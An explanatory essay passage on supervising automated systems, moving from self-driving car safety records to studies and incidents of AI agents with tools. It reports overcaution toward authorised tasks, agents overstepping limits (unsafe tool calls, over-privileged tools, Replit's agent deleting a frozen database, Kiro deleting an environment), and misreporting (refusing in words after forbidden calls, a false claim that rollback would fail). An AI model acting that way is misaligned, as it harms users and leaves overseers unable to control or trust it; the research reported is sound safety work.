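When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and installed a camera system that alerted them when the driver looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's safety systems on, removed the one-second pause and made the software keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Before her death, Uber relied on an operator to make up for the software's known limits without checking whether operators were doing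 so.

### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Tesla's customers do much the same job as Uber's operator, but without her training or an employer who could dismiss them for using a phone. Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system that requires the driver's full attention, as Ott explains in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

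Many drivers don't give it that attention. The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two earlier crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Tesla's early cars mainly checked for force on the steering wheel, which reveals little about where a driver is looking. Tesla later began using a cabin camera as well. MIT researchers reported in 2021 that Tesla owners looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on than when driving manually.

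In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, closed an investigation in which it had analysed 467 crashes involving Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. We can't determine from these counts whether Autopilot makes crashes more likely, because they leave out the miles that drivers completed safely. But they suggest that the Tempe operator's lapse was common. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the attention warnings, and NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

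In October 2025, NHTSA also began investigating reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles, and by December the agency was reviewing 62 complaints, according to Ott. Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Regulators say that many drivers in the accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically. Both statements can be true, since a Level 2 system isn't expected to detect its own mistakes and its driver has to notice them without help.

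In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame, holding Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026).

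Tesla appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The dispute is partly about whether a manufacturer has to design for driver inattention that it can predict. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict.

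Fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes one in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a school board member. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports others from NHTSA's records. "Engaged" means only that the system was on. The public can't easily tell whether the system or the driver made the decisive mistake, because NHTSA publishes the records with details blacked out.

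Whether supervised FSD is safer than ordinary driving is also in dispute. Tesla claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company, replies in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes are growing faster than miles driven. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which airbags deployed rose 186% on city roads and 160% on highways from a year earlier. But city roads' share of FSD miles also grew, from 36% to 42% over about a year. City driving is more complex, so the overall crash rate could rise even if FSD drove as well as before on each type of road.

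Both sides' figures measure the software together with a driver who corrects some of its errors, so even an excellent record would not prove that the driver is unnecessary.

Tesla has nevertheless begun to remove the supervisor from its own taxis. It launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them by August 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that Tesla has removed the monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and that it claimed one million unsupervised miles in early September.

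On 3 September, Tesla also put its Cybercab into service in Austin. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who noticed a problem couldn't take over. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, the agency began evaluating a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition is based on three videos, and *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists no crashes or injuries. At the end of 2026, customers were supervising millions of Tesla's cars, and the company also had a much smaller fleet that mostly ran with nobody at the wheel.

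### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has much more experience without a driver. It reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The crash counts in the table are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from those counts as if the human rate were known exactly, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

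| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault, and includes injuries to people outside its cars. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries against 169 expected. A likely reason is that careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

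The results depend on the human benchmark. Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This is much fairer than using a national average, because crash rates vary widely between places. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

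NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 is still 74% lower. The figures for airbags and serious injuries aren't adjusted this way. An error in the correction therefore couldn't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

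Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as very old cars with little safety technology. In an insurance study that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers of recent cars, and 92% fewer than human drivers in general, so older cars explain little of the gap. We still don't know how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers or with professional taxi drivers, because nobody publishes suitable mileage figures for those groups.

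Outsiders can check much of this work. Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that NHTSA requires and lets anyone download the underlying data. Peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, though Waymo's own researchers led that work. An early version, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million Waymo miles, 85% fewer than the human rate of 2.80. The company has since driven 38 times as far with a similar result, although the benchmark has changed. ArenaEV quotes a researcher, Flannagan, who considers the consistency across cities a strength.

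Hawkins, transportation editor of *The Verge*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The comparison covers no appreciable snow, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and combines years of different software versions. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to them, because police records treat human drivers the same way. These gaps limit how far we can generalise, but they are unlikely to account for a reduction of about 80% in injury crashes on ordinary city streets.

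### How many miles it takes to show that a car rarely kills

Deaths are much harder to assess than injuries because they are so rare. Suppose a fleet has a constant rate of r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently. The probability of no deaths in n miles is then

P(0) = e⁻ʳⁿ

We set this probability to 5% to find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. That gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

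The US traffic death rate has recently been about 1.1 to 1.2 per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles a fleet would need to drive without an event before the upper bound on its event rate fell to the human rate. The first two rows use Waymo's local benchmarks.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
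| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 to 0.012 | 250 to 270 million |

With no deaths in 271.3 million miles, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. To show with the same confidence that it was ten times safer than humans, it would need about 2.5 billion miles without a death.

However, at least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him. Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but human death rates also include deaths caused by someone else's mistake. Counting both deaths raises the upper bound to about 6.3/n, or 2.3 per 100 million miles,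 about twice the US rate.

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether their fatal crash rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers, and Waymo agrees. The US rate is also a rough benchmark, since it includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both.

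Teslarati reports that Tesla described its first 380,000 unsupervised miles as free of notable incidents. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about a 29% chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash, so Tesla's record is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. New software makes safety harder to assess, because miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about its replacement.

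### What replaces the supervisor

A company that removes the driver has to find other ways to handle situations that its software can't. One is to restrict where and when the car drives. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, can include a map, a maximum speed and the weather.

Such limits don't guarantee that the car can handle everything within them. Uber's software engaged only on routes that Uber had mapped, and Uber limited testing to 45 mph and excluded heavy rain and snow. Herzberg was crossing a road well inside those limits.

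When a Level 4 car can't continue, it has to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Stopping is often safe, but not on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than staying in traffic, but the software had misclassified the collision.

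Waymo's cars can also request help. Remote assistance staff give the software information about unusual situations, such as whether a lane is closed, while the software continues to drive. A slow answer will normally delay the car instead of causing a crash, so a remote assistant doesn't need the reflexes that Uber expected of its operator. The assistant also answers specific questions, and doesn't have to watch for hours while a car drives correctly. But the software has to detect that it needs help, and in Tempe, Uber's software didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

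Motorhead argues that five interventions by Tesla's remote operators cast doubt on the company's claim to Level 4. Whether they do depends on what the operators did. Moving a car that has already stopped safely is compatible with Level 4. But if a remote person has to take over a moving car to prevent a crash, that person is still supervising it, and faces a video delay as well as the usual problems of supervision.

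### When every car makes the same mistake

Companies can also correct a fault across a whole fleet at once, because a recall of driverless cars may require only new software. This is an advantage over human drivers, who can't all learn from one person's accident, but every car has the fault until the correction works.

In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near its schools at the start and end of the school day, and Waymo declined. In December, Waymo recalled its fleet of 3,067 vehicles because of the fault. The district reported further violations after the recall, and the NTSB opened an investigation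 in January 2026.

Nobody was hurt in the Austin incidents, so they don't appear in Waymo's injury statistics. The district found the pattern because it had cameras on its buses and could compare the recordings. A parent who saw a single car pass a bus would have had no reason to suspect thousands of others.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 exposed a different shared weakness. A fire at an electrical substation left about 130,000 customers without power, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to continue. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that its staff fell behind because so many requests arrived at once. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams,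 and Waymo suspended its service.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. Seventeen human assistants can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 200. It can't hire the extra assistants during the power cut, and paying them to sit idle for the rest of the year would be expensive.

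Waymo's confirmation requests were a sensible precaution for any single car, but they caused trouble because every car took the same precaution and relied on the same staff. In response, Waymo planned to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That should reduce requests in the next power cut, but a flood or an earthquake could cause the whole fleet to send a different kind of request at once.

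## The same language model tested with and without tools

The earlier cases don't show how much of the risk comes from the deployment mode, because the technology differs too. A sepsis monitor and a self-driving car, for example, differ in much more than whether a person carries out the action. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can give the same model the same harmful request first in a plain chat and then with software tools it can operate, and see whether its behavior changes.

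Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and usually check the training by reading the models' replies. A chat model can refuse in text alone, but a model with tools also has to refrain from making the tool call that would carry out the request. In 2026, several research groups tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool calls.

### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

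Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. The prompts came in triples, each containing three versions of the same request. The first version was a plain chat message. The second gave the model five tools suited to the field, such as one that retrieves a patient's record or one that changes a student's grade. The third offered the same tools and put more pressure on the model to comply. Five openly available models each received the 384 harmful triples.

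The researchers defined 20 forbidden actions, one for each tool, that a simple program could recognise from the tool call. Examples include requesting protected health data and leaving out a required approval number. The program raised few false alarms, flagging between 1.4% and 3.4% of each model's benign runs.

Their main measure, conditioned divergence, counts only the requests that a model refused in chat:

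conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

For example, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, about 150 of those 289 requests led to an unsafe call, so its conditioned divergence was 52%. A model can't change its score just by refusing more or less often in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, all harmful requests | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
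|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and extra pressure made much less difference than access to tools did.

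Llama and Qwen3 both made unsafe tool calls less often for requests they had refused in chat. The table implies that Llama made an unsafe call for 23% of the requests it had refused and about 48% of those it hadn't. For Qwen3 the figures were 52% and about 62%, so its chat refusals were a poor guide to what it would do with tools.

Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low score doesn't mean that it used its tools carefully. For each of the five models, at least 73% of the calls made in response to harmful requests were unsafe.

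The company that deploys a model can change these results through its standing instructions. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, Gemma's conditioned divergence fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3's was still 39%, down from 63%.

In one run, Gemma declined to fetch a patient's full record without a proper access request and asked for the patient's number. In the same turn, it issued a call for the full record with a number it had made up. The researchers recorded the calls without executing them. A call with an invented number would probably fail in a real hospital, so some of these unsafe calls would do no harm.

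The models are also much weaker than the best ones available in 2026. Llama's result is uncertain because it made unsafe calls for 29% of harmful requests in the main experiment, but for 45% to 61% in the baseline runs of later tests in the same paper.

### Tools or wording

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. The chat versions didn't mention tools, while the other versions told the model to use specific ones. A model might comply more often because the instructions are more specific, whether or not it has any tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having tools.

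*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating them. The researchers gave eight open models the same harmful requests, word for word, and changed only the instructions and tools around them, one step at a time. The table shows the average refusal rate at each step and the models whose rates fell most and least overall.

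| Condition | Average of eight models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Instructions for an agent, but no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Tools available, but told to answer in words | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| Tools available, and told to use them | 53% | 10% | 78% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made almost no difference to how often it refused. All eight models refused less often once they had tools, even though the instructions still asked for a written answer. Refusals fell further when the instructions asked for a tool call.

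This is the best evidence in these studies that the deployment mode itself affects a model's behaviour. However, the team used a language model to judge refusals in the chat answers and a program to look for the harmful call in the conditions with tools, so some of the difference could come from the change of method. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because refusals fell again between the last two conditions, which the team scored in the same way.

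### The refusal direction

Both teams also looked inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. Gupta and colleagues averaged these vectors over harmful chat prompts, did the same for benign ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(benign)

The vector r, scaled to length 1, is called the refusal direction. Its dot product with the model's current vector measures how strongly the prompt registers along that direction. Earlier research had found that removing the component along this direction could make a chat model stop refusing.

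When tools were available, the average score fell in every model except Llama. In all five models, a low score predicted an unsafe call fairly well, with an AUC (the measure used for the sepsis monitors) between 0.76 and 0.86. A developer could therefore use a low score as a warning signal.

The researchers tested whether the lower score was causing the unsafe calls by raising it in each run with tools to match the score in the corresponding chat. If the lower score were the only cause, this should have eliminated the unsafe calls. It eliminated only 13% of Llama's, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen3's and 34% of Command R's. It eliminated 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few to begin with.

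Most of the repaired runs contained no tool call, and between 80% and 96% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on which action it chooses, which makes it a crude control. Strengthening the signal in Qwen3 as far as possible without garbling its output reduced unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also reduced tool use on benign requests from 66% to 48%.

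The name "refusal direction" is also misleading, because removing the direction made three of the models refuse less in chat but made Qwen3 and Gemma refuse more. A single direction may be too simple to describe how these models refuse.

Rodríguez and colleagues' results suggest another reason why the repair failed so often. They found that when tools were available, a model's internal state still clearly encoded how harmful a request was, but the model refused only at a much higher level of perceived harm. If that is true of Gupta and colleagues' models too, restoring the signal to its chat level wouldn't be enough, because a model with tools needs a stronger signal to refuse. The two teams studied mostly different models, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

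### A refusal in words after a forbidden call

Models from leading developers have shown a related fault. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 runs in February 2026. It compared each model's actions with what it wrote afterwards. The models had tools in every run, although Gupta and colleagues describe this earlier study as comparing chat with tool use.

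In some runs, the model refused in words after making a forbidden call. This happened 219 times across the six models even when their instructions emphasised safety. The rate depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. With safety instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made a forbidden call in 1% of the runs in which it refused.

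An overseer who reads only the chat would think the model had declined these requests. In some runs, the model may have innocently looked up a record, found that it was confidential and then refused to share it. But opening a patient's file without permission is already a breach, and the patient cannot tell that it happened.

The study is less useful for ranking the models. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of its runs, and the other models did so in 21% to 33% of theirs. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs with those instructions. In runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The test makes such low rates likely, because in most of its fields any call to a tool that retrieved data counted as forbidden.

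Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden tool calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but less personal data reached their answers. With neutral instructions, the share of runs with such a leak fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to manipulate it. It then justified going ahead on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls, and tried to read four passwords and keys for a live computer system. The blocking software stopped it. If a company leaves out such controls because it trusts the model's judgement, the same reasoning would expose the passwords. Boeing made a similar mistake when it relied on pilots to correct MCAS.

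Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) reported a larger effect in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They had Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B handle transfers at a simulated bank that allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and prohibited splitting a larger sum. Violations rose from 0% without tools to as much as 85% with them. In one example, a user asked to transfer $2,000, and the model refused in chat but sent $1,000 twice when it had tools.

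The 0% is partly a result of the test's design, because a model without tools can't transfer money. A fairer baseline is how often the model's written answers broke the bank's rules. Llama's never did, so its 85% with tools on ambiguously worded requests is still a large increase. Mistral broke the rules on 18% of requests presented as emergencies, both with and without tools. The effect of tools therefore varied with the model and the kind of request, and a single simulated bank can't show how large it would be elsewhere.

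### Whether the user authorised the action

All these tests treat some requests as harmful and measure how the model responds to them. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this approach suits chatbots but not agents. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a developer can prevent harm by training the model not to write them. But a command to delete a customer's account looks the same whether the customer asked for it or a stranger hid the instruction in an email.

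Li and Zhao locate the harm in the relation between an action and the authority behind it. Let A be the authority that the user granted and auth(a) the authority that action a exercises. The agent goes too far when

auth(a) ⊄ A

which means that the action uses some power outside the grant. Suppose a user asks an agent to empty one folder, and the agent deletes the files with a tool that has access to the whole drive. The folder is empty, as requested, but the agent has exercised more authority than it needed, and a small error could have erased everything.

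A filter that reads only the model's text can't detect this, because the text doesn't show what the user authorised. A score that counts refusals of harmful requests and completions of benign ones can't either, because it would give the same mark to an agent that used a tool limited to the folder. Li and Zhao therefore want separate measures of whether an agent does what the user wanted, stays within its authority and ignores instructions from outsiders.

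Li and Zhao cite experiments in which training models to resist malicious instructions backfired. The trained models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of benign tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. In one set of attacks, a trained model deleted user accounts 78% of the time, although the original had refused. Li and Zhao think such training teaches models to react to suspicious wording, because the text the models read doesn't contain the facts about authority.

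Even when nobody is attacking them, agents also take more authority than they need. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of this behaviour, describes models that, when asked about several items, choose a tool with access to everything even though they could have used a narrower tool several times.

Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe. They want developers to apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires, and to enforce it with software outside the model.

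### Risky-looking tasks that are allowed

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, built a test from 1,000 harmful tasks by writing four versions of each. The versions used the same tools and similar steps, but differed in whether the task looked risky and whether it was allowed.

Suppose an agent is asked to publish a list of stolen passwords. If the passwords are fake and the page belongs to a closed training exercise, the task is harmless, however alarming it sounds. Sending a monthly report to its usual recipients sounds routine, but it may be forbidden if the agent opens the report and finds patients' names. In both cases, the agent has to base its decision on facts that it may discover only after it starts work.

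The researchers tested 17 systems, some of them models inside commercial agent software. The table shows seven of them.

| System | Completed risky-looking authorised tasks | Blocked routine-looking unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
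| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 blocked nearly every unauthorised action but failed to complete about seven in ten of the authorised tasks that looked risky. The tasks probably weren't too difficult, since an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 90.2% of them, compared with 37.1% for the standard version. The uncensored version also let through far more unauthorised actions. Excessive caution therefore probably caused many of GPT-5.5's failures. Like fighter pilots with an intrusive safety system, people whose agent keeps refusing legitimate work may loosen its restrictions or replace it.

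The strongest models in this test blocked almost everything they should have, so we shouldn't conclude that every model becomes reckless once it has tools. We can't tell whether these models are better than GPT-5.2 and the others that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, because the two tests use different tasks and rules.

The software around the model also affected the results. OpenClaw is an agent program that encourages the model to keep using its tools until it finishes. It raised GPT-5.5's completion rate by about eight percentage points without reducing the share of unauthorised actions blocked. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, left both figures almost unchanged.

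Li and Zhao are right that a refusal rate is a poor measure of an agent's safety, since GPT-5.5 could score almost perfectly on refusals while leaving most of this authorised work undone. Their claim that training can't help is harder to defend. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to revise an agent's written reasoning before each action. Across ten systems, these revisions raised the completion of risky-looking authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and the blocking of routine-looking unauthorised actions by 5.4 points. GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled to 57.8%, and it still blocked 99.5% of those unauthorised actions. But its safety score over all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

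The add-on learned from examples and read the same kind of text as the agent, with no list of permissions to consult. But Yang and colleagues had made sure an agent could find out what was allowed by inspecting its surroundings. Li and Zhao's argument is stronger where that information is missing.

Two studies of how agents choose between tools also suggest that missing information is only part of the problem. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labels showing how much authority each tool carries made agents less likely to choose a powerful tool before trying the ordinary ones. Irrelevant labels in the same format didn't have this effect. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), additional training significantly reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools. Both results suggest that models can learn to avoid tools more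 powerful than they need, at least when a task offers a clear choice between a weaker tool and a stronger one.

The exact figures from Yang and colleagues' test deserve some caution. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and language models also scored the runs from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. Human reviewers came within one point of the automatic score in 91% of comparisons for helpfulness and 97% for risk, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

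### Permission checks outside the model

Even a well-trained model will sometimes attempt an action it shouldn't, so there is a good case for checking permissions outside the model. Li and Zhao propose separate software that would compare each tool call with what the user had authorised, then allow the call, narrow it or ask a person. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment supports this approach, because their blocking software reduced leaks without changing what the models attempted.

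Someone still has to tell the software what the user has authorised. That is easy for a limit on bank transfers but much harder for a request to "sort out my inbox", which might or might not include deleting old messages. Li and Zhao list this as an unsolved problem.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, each $1,000 transfer was within the limit, but the agent broke the rules by making two for the same payment. A better check would keep track of earlier calls and would also need to detect when two transfers are for the same payment.

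The software will therefore have to refer some decisions to a person. None of these experiments had a person who could approve or reject tool calls while the agent was working, so they measure what models attempt without that check.

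## Software agents that delete data, and the people asked to approve their actions

In most tests of agents, a wrong tool call does no damage because researchers only record it or simulate its effects. But companies have connected agents to live databases and servers, usually with a customer or an engineer in charge. Two incidents from 2025 are publicly documented in enough detail for us to work out what that person could have done.

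### Replit's agent and the frozen database

Replit lets people build software by describing it in plain language. Its agent writes the code, runs it and manages the database behind it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried the service and posted about it on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

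Lemkin had authorised the agent to build his application but had since declared a freeze on code and actions. The agent also had a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). Both rules existed only as text for the model to read, and no software enforced the freeze. The agent could reach the production database while working on the development version.

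The agent deleted Lemkin's data without requesting approval. According to its output, the deletion took seconds, so Lemkin could not have known about it until it was over. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent then produced a message saying the system had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, but he restored the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said rollbacks covered database changes. The agent's false claim could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

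The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after its queries returned nothing, and many news reports treated this as a confession. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the cause. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, so its account is weak evidence of why it deleted the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures don't rely on the model to obey an instruction. Code freezes were harder to fix, and SaaStr later described them as still "a large issue" and argued that critical systems need controls that an agent cannot bypass.

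### Kiro and the thirteen-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. The outage affected one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report and Amazon's reply.

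Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. In a public response, it blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argues that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default. It also says that no customers contacted it about the interruption.

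The engineers had authorised Kiro to make changes, but neither side claims that anyone specifically approved the deletion. The newspaper's sources said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

Amazon's response doesn't mention when an engineer first noticed the problem. Someone approving each action could have prevented the deletion. But a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". If so, they may not have known about the problem until the service failed. AWS eventually restored the service, and The Decoder mentions no lost data, so the lasting harm was probably small.

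Amazon convincingly explains why the deletion was possible. It doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete a live environment, or show whether an engineer with the same permissions would have done so. The company has since required peer review for access to production systems. That requirement doesn't settle who was to blame, because it protects against rash actions by engineers as well as agents.

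The two sides also disagree about how often this happens. Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another of its AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". After later outages outside AWS, the company said only one of the incidents it was reviewing related to AI and none involved AI-written code, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also said junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

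### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include both cases in their study of 695 incidents, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched two public databases, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026, for known agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against news reports and discarded 255 that involved no real agent, caused no actual harm, or caused harm that didn't arise between the agent and the people around it.

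The search missed some relevant cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the other records at random, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the databases contain roughly 230 more. However, none of the 23 required a new category.

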